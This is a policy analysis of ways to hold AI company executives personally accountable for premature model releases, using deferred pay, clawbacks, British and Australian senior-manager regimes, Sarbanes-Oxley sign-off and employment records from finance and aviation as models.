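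Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, resigned that spring because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He refused to sign, although he estimated that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. Most people in his position would probably have signed.

After the news site Vox reported the terms, Sam Altman said he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad power over vested equity. Within days OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. It also removed the promise from its standard exit papers and later gave former employees the same access to share sales as current employees. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June asking AI companies not to punish people who raise concerns about risk.

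OpenAI says it never took anyone's vested equity, so the threat alone was enough to discourage former staff from speaking out. A clawback for reckless releases would give the company the same kind of power again, and the people with the most to lose would include former safety staff who know where the release process failed. If firm A could reclaim $4 million from a former executive on a vague ground such as "conduct harmful to the company", she might hesitate to tell an investigator what she saw.

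Careful drafting can reduce the risk of retaliation. The clause should apply only to a specific release that the person approved, and only after serious harm. It should say that speaking to regulators, courts or the press is never a ground for recovering pay. Someone outside the company's management should decide whether to recover it, and the person should be able to appeal before losing any money. California's SB 53 would help an employee who lost her pay for reporting a danger, but a clear contract term would protect a departed executive better than a lawsuit over her former employer's motives.

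### The executive at month 30 and in year six

At month 30, neither American rule gives firm A a claim against the executive, because the accounts are correct. If firm A had adopted a British-style clawback, covering misconduct and failed risk management for seven years from the award, it could demand back her $4 million of vested shares and the $1 million reward for shipping early.

In banking, 70% of problems surface within four years, so if AI is similar, at least 70% of harms would surface within the seven years. With a 10% added chance of serious harm, her expected loss from skipping the tests would then be at least 0.10 × 0.70 × $5 million, or $0.35 million. If every harm surfaced in time, it would be $0.50 million. Both figures are well above the $0.09 million she risked without clawback but still below the $1 million reward.

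A law could also make firm B apply firm A's decision to the $12 million of shares it gave her as a buy-out, as British banks must. The two companies could then recover the whole $16 million grant and the $1 million reward for seven years. Her expected loss would be at least $1.19 million, more than the reward for skipping the tests. But this assumes that the companies recover every dollar. If only 70% of harms surface in time, they would have to recover 84% of the $17 million for her expected loss to match the reward.

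Now suppose investigators find the harm in month 66. Malus has nothing left to cut because all her shares, including those from firm B, vested by month 48. A clawback limited to three years, like Rule 10D-1, would already have expired. The seven-year clawback would still have 18 months to run, which may be barely enough time to trace the harm to the model, establish what she knew and hear her side. The British extension to ten years exists for such cases, but firm A would need to open its investigation before month 84 to use it.

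By the time a clawback is triggered, an executive who left Firm A may have sold her shares, spent the money on a house or moved abroad. The shares may be worth ten times their value at vesting, or nothing, so the contract would have to specify whether she owes the shares themselves, their value at vesting or what she sold them for. If she owed only the value at vesting, she could keep a large gain from the company's growth, even if some of that growth came from a model she released too early.

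Firm A could avoid most of the collection problem by placing part of each award with an independent custodian after it vests. The executive would own the shares and could sell enough to pay her tax, but the custodian would hold the rest until the seven years ended, even if she moved to firm B. Wells Fargo recovered most of its money from awards it still controlled, and custody would let an AI company recover awards in a similar way for longer.

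Recruits would dislike having a custodian hold their shares, especially now that companies let staff sell shares before a listing. They would accept it more easily if it covered only a small group, such as the people who approve releases, and a fixed sum per release that shrinks over the years if no serious harm occurs. The custodian would also have to keep holding the shares if firm A changed ownership, because a buyer that acquired only the company's technology and staff, as Microsoft did with Inflection, would have no duty to pursue anyone.

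## Named responsibility and personal sign-off

Deferral and clawback both leave a company to judge its own former executive, and companies have little reason to investigate closely. In British finance, public regulators can judge the executive instead. A bank must tell them in advance which senior person is responsible for each part of its business, and they can fine that person years later, wherever she then works. The United States has a narrower rule, under which a person signs a company's accounts and can go to prison if she knows they are false.

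### How the British regime works

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime started with banks in March 2016 and now covers insurers and most other financial firms. It grew out of a parliamentary commission's complaint that senior bankers had escaped blame for the 2008 crisis by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making", according to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). It has five main parts:

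1. Approval by a regulator. The bank checks that a candidate is honest, competent and financially sound. It then asks the PRA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or both for permission to appoint her to one of the listed senior posts, such as chief executive, finance chief, head of risk, or chief of operations, who answers for technology.
2. A statement of responsibilities. This document lists what she will answer for. Some duties, such as whistleblowing and outsourcing, appear on the regulators' own list, and the bank must divide them among its senior managers. It must also keep a map of who holds what, which makes gaps easier to spot.
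3. The duty to take reasonable steps. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can penalise her for failing to do what someone in her position could reasonably have done to prevent it.
4. Conduct rules. Nearly all staff must act with integrity, use skill and care, and be open with the regulators. Senior managers must also control their part of the business effectively, delegate with care, and disclose anything the regulators would reasonably expect to hear about.
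5. Fitness certification. Below the senior managers are staff whose work could still do serious damage. They need no regulator's approval, but their employer must certify that they are fit for the role when it hires them and every year after that. It must also ask their former employers for references.

The regulator has to prove that a senior manager failed to take reasonable steps. A law Parliament passed in 2013 would have required the manager to show that she had taken them. Banks objected that this would frighten off good candidates, and the government dropped the requirement before it applied to anyone.

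The same 2013 law made it a crime for a senior manager to make a decision that causes a bank to fail, if she knew of the risk and her conduct fell far below a reasonable standard. The maximum sentence is seven years. Prosecutors don't appear to have used it.

### After the manager leaves

A senior manager stays accountable for what happened while she held the post. Regulators can open a case after she has resigned, up to six years after they learn of the misconduct, however old the decision is. For harms that take a decade to surface, malus and clawback will usually have expired, leaving personal liability to a regulator.

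FCA rules forbid a regulated firm to pay a penalty that the FCA has imposed on a present or former employee, and they also forbid insurance against such penalties. If a fined employee moves to another regulated firm, the ban covers both firms, though either may still pay her lawyers.

The closest case to a bad AI release is a failed computer migration at the British bank TSB. In April 2018 TSB moved its 5.2 million customers onto a new platform, which a sister company, Sabis, had built and would run. The platform failed at launch, and many customers couldn't reach their money. TSB had named its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, as the senior manager responsible. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that he hadn't made sure TSB properly assessed Sabis's ability to run the platform, and had accepted Sabis's assurances about readiness too easily.

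The PRA fined Abarca £81,620 in April 2023, after he had left TSB. It didn't have to show that he knew the launch would fail, or work out whose job it had been to ask whether it would. But the case took five years, and the fine was tiny compared with the £48.65 million that TSB paid.

### Signatures under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign every annual and quarterly report. Each certifies that they have read the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood and presents the company's finances fairly. Each also takes responsibility for the company's internal controls, and certifies that they have recently evaluated them and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls and any fraud by the people who run those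 controls.

Section 906 requires a shorter statement backed by criminal penalties. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if she does so wilfully.

In Britain, a senior manager can be at fault for carelessly doing the job described in their statement of responsibilities. American executives instead certify their company's financial reports, and prosecutors must show that they knew a report was wrong. This requirement protects honest executives, but also those who deliberately avoided finding out. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. All five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Scrushy said they had hidden it from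 him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

A signature still counts after the signer changes employers, because it records what they claimed to know on a particular day. But the five-year limit for federal prosecutors would run from the signing. If the executive at firm A had signed a false certificate on the day of the release and a harm surfaced in month 66, prosecutors would be six months too late, while a British regulator's six-year limit would only just have started.

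### Australia and Ireland

Australia introduced its Banking Executive Accountability Regime in 2018 and replaced it from 2024 with the Financial Accountability Regime, which also covers insurers and pension funds. It combines named responsibility with deferred pay. Companies must defer at least 40% of an accountable executive's variable pay for four years and cut it if she breaches her duties. Senior managers register with the regulators but don't need their approval, and more junior staff are not certified. The regulators can disqualify an executive, but breaching the accountability duties does not in itself expose her to a fine, so discipline depends mostly on her own board. The regulator had taken no enforcement action under the earlier regime by early 2021, according to Macquarie University's *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line*.

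Ireland's Senior Executive Accountability Regime took effect for banks, insurers and some investment firms in July 2024. Until legislation in 2023, the Irish central bank had to establish a breach by the company before it could penalise a manager who had taken part. The British duty to take reasonable steps still depends on a breach by the company. The Irish approach would suit AI better in at least one situation, where a large company has hired a start-up's founders and left behind a shell that regulators have little reason to pursue.

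### What people in finance think of it

Most of the evidence on these regimes consists of opinions. The PRA surveyed 140 firms, and about 120 replied. Among senior managers, 94% said the British regime had improved behaviour in the industry. About 70% of the PRA's own supervisors said it had helped them hold people to account.

Firms have a reason to answer favourably when their regulator asks about its own rules, and the PRA itself advised caution. Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample was also small, at less than 10% of the 1,500 institutions the regulator oversees. A survey by UK Finance, the industry's trade body, had similar weaknesses. It covered 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and concluded that banks had become more cautious about taking risks, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*.

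The Banking Standards Board asked a wider group of bank employees whether their leaders took responsibility, "especially if things go wrong". The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. These respondents had less to gain from praising the regime, but the set of banks surveyed changed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

Interviews give a more mixed picture. *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (Hickman and Brener, 2025) reports the views of people who had run the regime or worked under it. They described a burst of effort in 2016, after which the regulators' attention moved elsewhere. They agreed that documentation and accountability had improved but disagreed about culture. The lack of enforcement bothered them little, except for the signal it sent. Hickman (2023) had earlier judged the regime sound in principle but disappointing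 in practice, in *Reforming Bank Culture*.

*Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh, 2023) combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organisations in Australia. Senior executives felt more accountable under the country's accountability rules and thought more deliberately about risk. In *Before the horse has bolted*, Sheedy argues that subordinates copy a diligent boss, so the effect spreads down the organisation. However, the survey and interview respondents were describing their own diligence, which most people rate generously.

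### What changed in practice

Official records show much less activity than the surveys suggest. In the first four and a half years, firms reported to the PRA only 16 cases of disciplinary action against senior managers for breaching the conduct rules, although there were about 7,850 senior posts. They reported 104 such cases among certified staff. The PRA called these numbers modest. Firms cut someone's pay after nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA could not show that the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent.

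In the year to September 2020 the PRA received 1,360 applications for approval and approved 1,146, while firms withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected anyone, but some firms probably withdrew because they expected a rejection.

Between January 2016 and 2020 the PRA opened investigations into 26 people, and most of the cases it had finished by then concerned older rules. When it fined Abarca in 2023, the regulators had completed only one other case against a senior manager under the new rules. That case was against Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, whom they fined a total of £642,430 in 2018 for trying to unmask a whistleblower. In the best-known case since then, a tribunal in 2025 upheld an industry ban on Staley and a fine of £1.1 million over a misleading letter that Barclays had sent the FCA about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He had left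 Barclays in 2021.

The regulators have shown that they can act against people who have left a firm, but they have rarely done so for poor control of a business, which is what a reckless AI release would usually count as.

None of these sources measured whether banks lent differently or lost less because of the regime. Measuring that would be hard because the rules took effect at all British banks at once, in the same year that longer deferral of bonuses began.

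Better evidence that personal liability restrains bankers comes from New England in the 1870s. Bankers there could lose their own property if their bank failed. States had passed laws protecting married women's property, so a banker who married after the change could keep his wife's wealth from his creditors. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran (2021) compared banks whose managers had married before and after these laws. Banks run by the better-protected men borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital in the depression that began in 1873. The effect was strongest where the wife was rich.

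This is measured behaviour, and comparing bankers by wedding date is cleaner than the comparisons in most modern studies. But those bankers faced nearly automatic losses that could ruin a household, whereas a modern senior manager faces a small chance of a fine after a long investigation.

Research on sign-off in the United States has been less encouraging. In the summer of 2002 the SEC ordered the heads of about 950 large companies to certify their accounts under oath. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues (2007) found that share prices hardly reacted to whether executives signed on time, which suggests that investors learned nothing new. However, Beverly Hirtle (2006) found that share prices rose at bank holding companies whose chief executives signed, especially those that were hardest for outsiders to assess. Signatures may be more informative where outsiders can see little, as with AI companies'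 safety testing.

Accounts also became more cautious after Sarbanes-Oxley, according to Gerald Lobo and Jian Zhou (2006). Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that companies manipulated earnings less in ways that auditors look for and more in ways that auditors can't object to, such as cutting research spending. Managers made the same switch after their companies adopted clawbacks. Certification arrived together with tougher audits and stricter penalties, so neither study shows that the signature alone caused these changes.

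The popular claim that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top instead of the bottom is unfounded. A 2012 paper reported this effect, but the same researchers failed to repeat it in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 because of fabricated data.

### The 2026 reforms

Britain is now loosening the regime. On 22 April 2026 the FCA and the PRA published changes that required no new legislation, and most took effect two days later (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) presents them as a way to reduce the burden on firms while keeping individual accountability strong.

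Many of the changes to the UK's Senior Managers & Certification Regime are minor. Criminal record checks on candidates are now valid for six months instead of three (Lewis Silkin, *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, 2026). The FCA also raised the size threshold for its strictest tier by 30%, so an asset manager now enters at £65 billion instead of £50 billion (Linklaters, *UK streamlines senior manager accountability processes*, 2026).

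A change that matters more for tracing decisions now lets firms send regulators revised statements of responsibilities within a six-month window, and only the latest version is required. If someone held a responsibility for only a few weeks in that window, regulators may never receive the document that named her. An AI regime that copied this rule could leave regulators without a record of who was responsible on the day of a release decision.

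On the same day, the Treasury announced that it would take certification out of statute and let the regulators decide what should replace it. The plan, set out in *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (HM Treasury, 2026), would also let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators, without waiting for approval. It would remove from statute detailed requirements on statements of responsibilities and the legal duty to report breaches of the conduct rules, though the regulators could put versions of them in their own rulebooks.

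Most of the 58 respondents to the Treasury's consultation supported ending statutory certification. Large firms said their managers were drawn into thousands of repetitive assessments each year, and several said the certificate had become a formality. Some reported that the regime put off candidates from abroad, particularly Americans. A minority said that certification gives staff below senior management a sense of personal accountability, and that standards would diverge without it, especially at smaller firms.

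On 22 October the regulators published their own proposal, which would end formal certification for about 139,000 people, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). The FCA estimates that the whole package would save firms £229.9 million a year, or about 53% of what the regime costs them. Firms would still have to check that staff were competent and suitable.

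For most staff below senior manager, firms would report only cases that ended in a final written warning or dismissal. At present they must also report suspensions, ordinary formal warnings and pay cuts. A bank that cancelled a trader's bonus for misconduct but kept him on would no longer have to report it. The FCA concedes that regulators could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm.

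The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents firms in London's insurance market, has called for faster implementation of the changes (Recamara, 2026, *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul*). Lawyers are warier of replacing approval with notification, which could let in "bad apples" (Law360, *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*). The record of withdrawn applications supports their concern, because a firm that only has to notify the regulator will have less reason to reconsider an appointment. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the changes could take effect in the second half of that year if Parliament passes the necessary bill.

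The reform's savings are easier to measure than its losses. Certifying 139,000 people is a burdensome way to find the few who are unfit, and the reform may well be right for banks. The cost argument against certification is much weaker for AI companies, which would have far fewer people to certify. Perhaps a few dozen people at each leading developer test models for dangerous abilities or design safeguards.

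### Who answers for AI inside a bank

Financial firms already have to apply the regime to the AI they use. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the regulators were not doing enough about the risks of AI in finance. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need before relying on an AI system. Witnesses had told the committee that some managers struggled to assess systems whose workings they couldn't see, and that fear of personal liability might be slowing adoption.

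The regulators told the committee that banks don't need a separate senior post for AI. At many firms responsibility will therefore fall to the chief of operations, who runs the technology, and the head of risk. Addleshaw Goddard doubts that other senior managers could avoid responsibility by pointing to those two. A manager who handles insurance claims is responsible for claims, including those that an AI system decides.

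The firm illustrates the difficulty with the example of a manager who approves a well-tested AI tool after advisers warn that it will sometimes behave unpredictably. Customers get decisions in two days instead of a month, and 95% of the outcomes are the same as before, but the other 5% go badly wrong. The lawyers think there are strong arguments that she isn't personally to blame, but say the point is arguable under present rules.

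The FCA's Mills Review, a study of AI's long-term effects on retail finance, warned that when firms delegate decisions to autonomous systems, the regulator may be unable to "identify a de facto responsible party". Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) quote and develop this warning in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. They argue that financial regulation assumes the people in charge can foresee and control risks, and that autonomous AI weakens both abilities. The FCA has since published findings on good practice in firms' use of AI, but David Rundle (2026), a partner at the law firm BCLP, wrote in November that they do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

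A British bank must currently name someone who answers for how it uses a model, but the company that released the model does not have to name anyone. This is part of the problem, because the bank's manager is the wrong person to ask about the model's limits. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know their models' limits and customers know how they will use them, but neither knows both. They would keep the regulated firm mainly responsible and make developers responsible in proportion to what they know and control.

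An executive who approves AI releases is better placed than a manager at a bank to meet a reasonable-steps test, because she can order more testing of the model, read the results and delay the launch. She can't foresee everything the model will do, but she can show what questions she asked about it.

### A statement of responsibilities for a release decision

A draft for firm A could look like this:

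| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Post | Head of Model Release. She holds the post from the date of signing until a named successor signs. |
| Decisions covered | Every decision to make a frontier model, or a substantially changed version, available to staff, customers or the public. Every later decision to weaken or remove a safeguard. |
| What she answers for | The company ran the tests that its safety framework requires. The safeguards worked when testers tried to break them. She weighed the remaining risk before approving. |
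| Powers | She can delay or refuse any release and order more tests. Only the chief executive can overrule her, in writing, and then answers for the decision. |
| Delegation | She may rely on the named heads of cybersecurity and biology testing for their findings. She must question them and record the answers. She may not delegate the decision. |
| Objections | She files every written objection from staff, with her reply. |
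| Limits | Other named people answer for training the model and for protecting its weights from theft. |
| Departure | She gives her successor and the regulator a list of open risks and unfinished tests. She remains answerable for her own decisions and keeps access to the records of them. |

The "Powers" entry is meant to prevent a company from giving the title to someone too junior to stop a launch and then letting that person take the blame for it. The delegation entry follows from the TSB case, where the fault was relying on a supplier's word.

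The statement of responsibilities describes the executive's job in general, so she would also need to sign a certification for each release. Using a form modelled on section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, she could certify that she has read the test results, that to her knowledge they are complete and accurate, and that she has told the board about every required test the company skipped and every threshold it changed since the last release.

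Suppose our executive signed both documents, left for firm B at month 12, and investigators found the harm at month 30. A regulator with British powers would first ask whether firm A had broken a rule. California's SB 53 has such a rule, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. If firm A's framework was so vague that the firm complied with it despite the harm, the case against her under the duty to take reasonable steps would fail. An Irish-style power to pursue her directly would help only if she had broken a rule that applied to her personally, such as a duty of skill and care.

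If firm A did break the rule, the statement settles whose area it was. What remains is whether she took reasonable steps, and that depends on the facts:

- If she skipped the tests to beat a rival, she has no defence. If her certificate left out the skipped tests, she has also lied to the board.
- If she ran every test and the attack used a method nobody had thought of, she took reasonable steps and faces no penalty.
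- If a head of testing gave her false results, she needs the record of her questions. Abarca's case suggests that a general assurance wouldn't be enough.
- If the chief executive overruled her in writing, the regulator pursues the chief executive.

Firm B would have learned nothing from any of this when it hired her, because nobody knew of the harm at month 12. Even if a regulator had to approve her new post, it would probably have done so. The benefit comes at month 30, when the regulator can act without help from firm A's board.

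The penalty can still be too small to deter a breach. The FCA takes away what a person gained directly from the breach and can add up to 40% of a year's income from the job, with room to adjust. Our executive would lose her $1 million reward for shipping early and, if the regulator counted $5 million as her annual income, up to another $2 million. If shipping early adds a 10% chance of serious harm, her expected loss is at most $300,000, well below the reward.

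But a public finding that named her could also reduce her future pay, as poor results did for the fund managers whose earnings fell by $664,000 a year. If she lost that much every year for ten years, her total loss would rise to $9.64 million and her expected loss to about $0.96 million, just under the $1 million reward. This estimate assumes that every harm comes to light and every case succeeds, and the British record gives no reason to expect that.

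The record of objections would most help an executive who argued against the release and resigned when firm A went ahead. She could point to the chief executive's written decision to overrule her, provided the regulator held a copy so that firm A could not suppress it.

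## Records that follow a person from one employer to the next

Firm B hires the executive at month 12 without knowing how she approved the release, and a regulator's power to fine her at month 30 doesn't help it make that decision. A record that followed her would tell firm B what to ask her about, and firm B could keep her away from release decisions if it disliked the answers. The record would carry no penalty, and firm B could still hire her. British financial firms, American brokerages and American airlines all use records of this kind.

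### References between British financial firms

Since March 2017 British banks have had to exchange references on people moving into senior or risky jobs, and most other financial firms now do the same. Under the FCA's *SYSC 22.2 Getting, giving and updating references*, a firm that wants to appoint a senior manager or director, or issue a fitness certificate, must try to get a reference from everyone who has employed the candidate in the past six years. A former employer that is a regulated firm must reply with everything it knows and reasonably considers relevant to the candidate's fitness for the job, going back six years, or further for serious misconduct.

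Employers use a standard form, reproduced in the FCA's *SYSC 22 Regulatory references*, to report the regulated posts a person held, any finding that the person was unfit, any discipline for breaking the conduct rules, and any other relevant information.

The duty continues for six years after she left. If the firm learns something in that time that would have changed the reference it sent, it must make reasonable inquiries about where she works now and send that employer the new information.

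In April 2026 the FCA cut the time it expects firms to take to provide a reference from six weeks to four. A more important change concerns people who resign during an investigation. Firms had told the FCA that the reference form might not bring out damaging information. According to the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), a firm should now consider including suspected misconduct if it has good grounds for its belief and has taken steps to verify it. It is no longer enough reason to omit the suspicion that the person left before the investigation ended.

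The FCA still does not require a firm to investigate a former employee, which leaves a large gap in the system. A firm that would rather not know what went wrong can truthfully report nothing. When formal certification ends, as planned, the regulators will also need a new trigger for references on staff below senior manager level.

### The American broker register

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokerage firms fund and Congress authorises, keeps a central register of everyone licensed to sell securities. When a broker leaves, the firm has 30 days to file a form giving the reason, and it must amend the form if it later learns of a mistake. The register also holds customer complaints, regulatory actions, criminal cases and personal bankruptcies.

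Anyone can search most of this on a free website, BrokerCheck. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting misconduct*, cite an estimate that the site had 263,478 visitors in one month of 2018. Brokerages consult the register before hiring, and FINRA uses it to choose which firms to inspect. Financial Planning's *Deleted* points out that BrokerCheck also covers people who have left the industry, since they may go on to sell something else to the same investors.

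FINRA publishes many complaints with little checking, because on average they help predict later misconduct. British firms must verify an allegation before they pass it on. The American approach catches more bad brokers but damages the reputations of more innocent ones.

### The Pilot Records Database

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop approaching Buffalo, New York, lost speed until its stall warnings went off. The captain pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one on the ground, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Bombardier DHC-8-400*.

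AIN (2010), an aviation news service, reported from the investigation that the captain had failed four FAA flying tests, three of them before Colgan hired him in 2005, and had left two failures off his application. Colgan had broken no rule. A 1996 law required airlines to ask a pilot's previous employers for five years of records, but Colgan could see his failed FAA tests only if he signed a waiver, and it never asked him for one, according to a separate report by AIN (2010). In *Testimony of the Honorable Mark V. Rosenker*, Rosenker told senators that in 2005 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, had recommended closing this gap.

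Congress ordered a central database of pilot records in 2010, after the victims' families campaigned for one. The FAA did not finish the rule until 2021, and the old system ended only in September 2024. Under the FAA's *Pilot Records Database* (2021), airlines and most other commercial operators must report a pilot's training results, failed drug tests, final disciplinary actions and reasons for leaving, usually within 30 days. The FAA adds failed tests, violations and accidents. An airline needs the pilot's consent to open the file, and must review it before the pilot starts flying for it. If an airline goes bankrupt, the trustee takes over the reporting.

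That last rule would matter for AI start-ups, because when a large company hires a start-up's founders and most of its staff, there may be nobody left to write a reference.

| | British references | Broker register | Pilot Records Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Former employers, when a new one asks | Brokerages, brokers and regulators | Employers and the FAA |
| Who can see it | The hiring firm | The public | A hiring airline, with the pilot's consent |
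| How long it lasts | Six years; no limit for serious misconduct | Usually ten years after leaving the industry; longer for serious cases | Until the pilot's death, or 99 years after birth |
| How the person can object | Comments on an allegation before the firm includes it | Asks arbitrators to erase it | Reports an error, and the FAA marks the entry "in dispute" |

It is too early to know whether the pilot database prevents accidents, and fatal airline crashes are so rare that its effect may never be measurable. The broker register provides much better evidence.

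### Who hires an adviser with a record

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used the register to follow about 1.2 million American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. They counted only disclosures that indicated wrongdoing, such as a complaint the firm settled or a regulator's final penalty. About 7% of advisers had at least one. These advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, so hiring firms have good reason to care about past misconduct.

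Firms often got rid of offenders, but many found work elsewhere in the industry:

| Of 100 advisers, one year later | After misconduct | Without misconduct that year |
|---|---|---|
| Still at the same firm | 52 | 81 |
| At another firm in the industry | 21 | 10 |
| Out of the industry | 27 | 9 |

Among those who left their firm after misconduct, 44% had a new job in the industry within a year, compared with 52% of others who left. The difference is small, given that any employer could look up the offence for free.

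Compared with colleagues who left the same firm at the same time, advisers who had committed misconduct joined firms that paid almost $15,000 a year less, employed about 25% fewer advisers, and already had more people with misconduct records. Misconduct raised an adviser's chance of leaving by about 33 percentage points at an average firm, but by only 24 at firms with unusually high misconduct. Egan and colleagues call this pattern "matching on misconduct".

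Firms differ in how much they dislike misconduct. If they didn't, none would hire an adviser whom another had just dismissed for it. A record that puts off the strict firms therefore makes the adviser cheaper for the rest to hire. Suppose ten firms are hiring and 20 people with bad records are looking for work. If nobody can see the records, each firm ends up with about two of them. If everyone can, and eight firms refuse to hire them, the other two firms get ten each. The industry has as many offenders as before, but they now work where managers are least likely to stop them.

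An AI company in a hurry might even count a bad safety record in an executive's favour if it shows that she overruled her testers and shipped on time.

Public records are supposed to let customers avoid firms that tolerate misconduct. Egan and colleagues found more misconduct at firms serving ordinary households, and in counties with more retired people and fewer graduates, which suggests that tolerant firms survive on customers who don't check the records. AI companies' large business customers probably would check. But the victims of a cyberattack carried out with a model never chose its developer, so they have no business to withdraw. A regulator could still use the records as FINRA does, by inspecting companies that employ many people with bad records.

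The study cannot show what effect a register has, because every adviser in it was on one. Measuring that effect requires comparing people whose records remained with people whose records disappeared.

### What happens when the record disappears

Brokers can ask arbitrators to erase a complaint. Honigsberg and Jacob found 6,660 such requests between 2007 and 2016, covering roughly 12% of the allegations that customers and firms made. Arbitrators granted 84% of the requests they decided on the merits. Brokers with an erased complaint were still 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, which means many of the erased complaints had been useful warnings.

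Brokers who win an erasure may differ from those who lose, so a simple comparison would mislead. Honigsberg and Jacob avoided this problem by using the fact that a computer randomly generates the list of possible arbitrators, and some lists are more lenient than others. Among brokers whose result depended on which list they received, those who won were 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firm than those who lost. The winners also went on to have about 0.31 more years with new allegations on average. Much of that increase consisted of complaints that they later had erased too.

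A visible record therefore affects careers, and perhaps conduct. Public visibility seems to matter. Brokers' current employers usually know about a complaint even if it is erased, and many firms' application forms don't ask about erased complaints. Honigsberg and Jacob take this as a sign that firms care more about public misconduct than private misconduct. So a confidential reference from one firm to another may have less effect than the American figures suggest.

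### Objections, and how existing systems answer them

Many American employers confirm only a former employee's job title and dates, because the employee could sue them for defamation if they said anything negative. This risk is easier to manage when the law requires employers to report. Congress protected airlines that share pilot records from most lawsuits unless they knowingly supply false information, and New York's highest court ruled in 2007 that brokers cannot sue for defamation over the form a firm files when they leave. California law already protects employers who answer reference requests honestly and on credible evidence, but a firm that sent an unprompted update after an employee had moved might not be protected. A rule requiring AI firms to send such updates would need to include its own protection from lawsuits.

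In Britain a former employee can still sue over a careless reference. The FCA's *SYSC 22.5 Giving references* tells firms to rely on documented fact, leave out mere suspicion, and normally let the person respond to an allegation before including it.

A company and a departing executive may both prefer a settlement in which she leaves and the company agrees to say nothing. Such a settlement would silence the company, unlike OpenAI's old exit agreements, which silenced the person who left. The FCA bars firms from signing any agreement that limits what they can disclose in a reference, however the employment ends. But a firm can still let someone go before it has established anything worth disclosing.

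Records also contain mistakes. An airline that learns of an error in a pilot's file has 10 days to correct it. If the airline disagrees that the entry is wrong, the entry stays marked as disputed until the airline completes a documented review. Pilots can read their own files at any time. A broker's rival or an AI executive's former boss would have to take such access into account when writing a record. Honigsberg and Jacob conclude from the erasure figures that regulators should do more to check allegations before publishing them and rely less on deleting them afterwards.

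The hardest objection to such records in AI is that many people contribute to a release, and a record might blame whoever signed off on it for the group's decision. One protection is to record what each person did without judging who was at fault. Another is to record every release, including the ones that went well. The NTSB advised in 2005 that one failed flying test in an otherwise good career should not count against a pilot, while several might. An employer can only make that judgement if it sees the whole career.

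Like personal liability, records could discourage staff from reporting problems. The FAA bars employers from adding anything to a pilot's record about a safety event that was disclosed through an approved voluntary reporting programme. An AI register could similarly exclude confidential warnings and keep only formal objections that people chose to put on file.

### An entry for a release decision

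Suppose firm A had to file an entry with a regulator on the day of each release. The entry for our executive might look like this, with the last two rows added later:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Release | Version 2 of the model, open to the public from 1 March |
| Approved by | The executive, as the chief executive's designee |
| Tests the safety framework required | 14, of which staff completed 11 |
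| Tests not run | Three on cyberattacks. Her written reason was the launch date. |
| Evidence she had | Titles and dates of the four test reports sent to her |
| Objections | The head of cybersecurity testing objected in writing on 27 February. She replied on 28 February. |
| Overruled by | Nobody |
| Month 30 | Investigators traced an attack on a hospital network to the model. One of the missing tests covered the method the attackers used. |
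| Her comment | The chief executive's office set the date and knew about the missing tests. |

A reader could check almost every line of the record against a dated document, and it contains no words like "reckless". Firm A files the main entry before anyone knows how the release will turn out, so the entry can't be coloured by hindsight or removed by a later settlement. Listing reports by title keeps firm A's test methods from a competitor.

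At month 12 firm B asks for her file and learns that she skipped three tests despite a written objection. Nobody has found any harm yet. Firm B can ask her why, hire her for a job that doesn't involve release decisions, or hire her for the same job. If it gives her the same job and she skips tests again, its lawyers will have to explain how it weighed the file.

At month 30 the regulator adds the attack to the central register and notifies firm B. Under the British system, firm A would have to do this, and its duty to send updates would last until month 84, long enough to cover a harm that surfaced in month 66. But firm A would be as reluctant to send an update as to send a reduction notice. With a central register, firm A also doesn't have to find out where she works.

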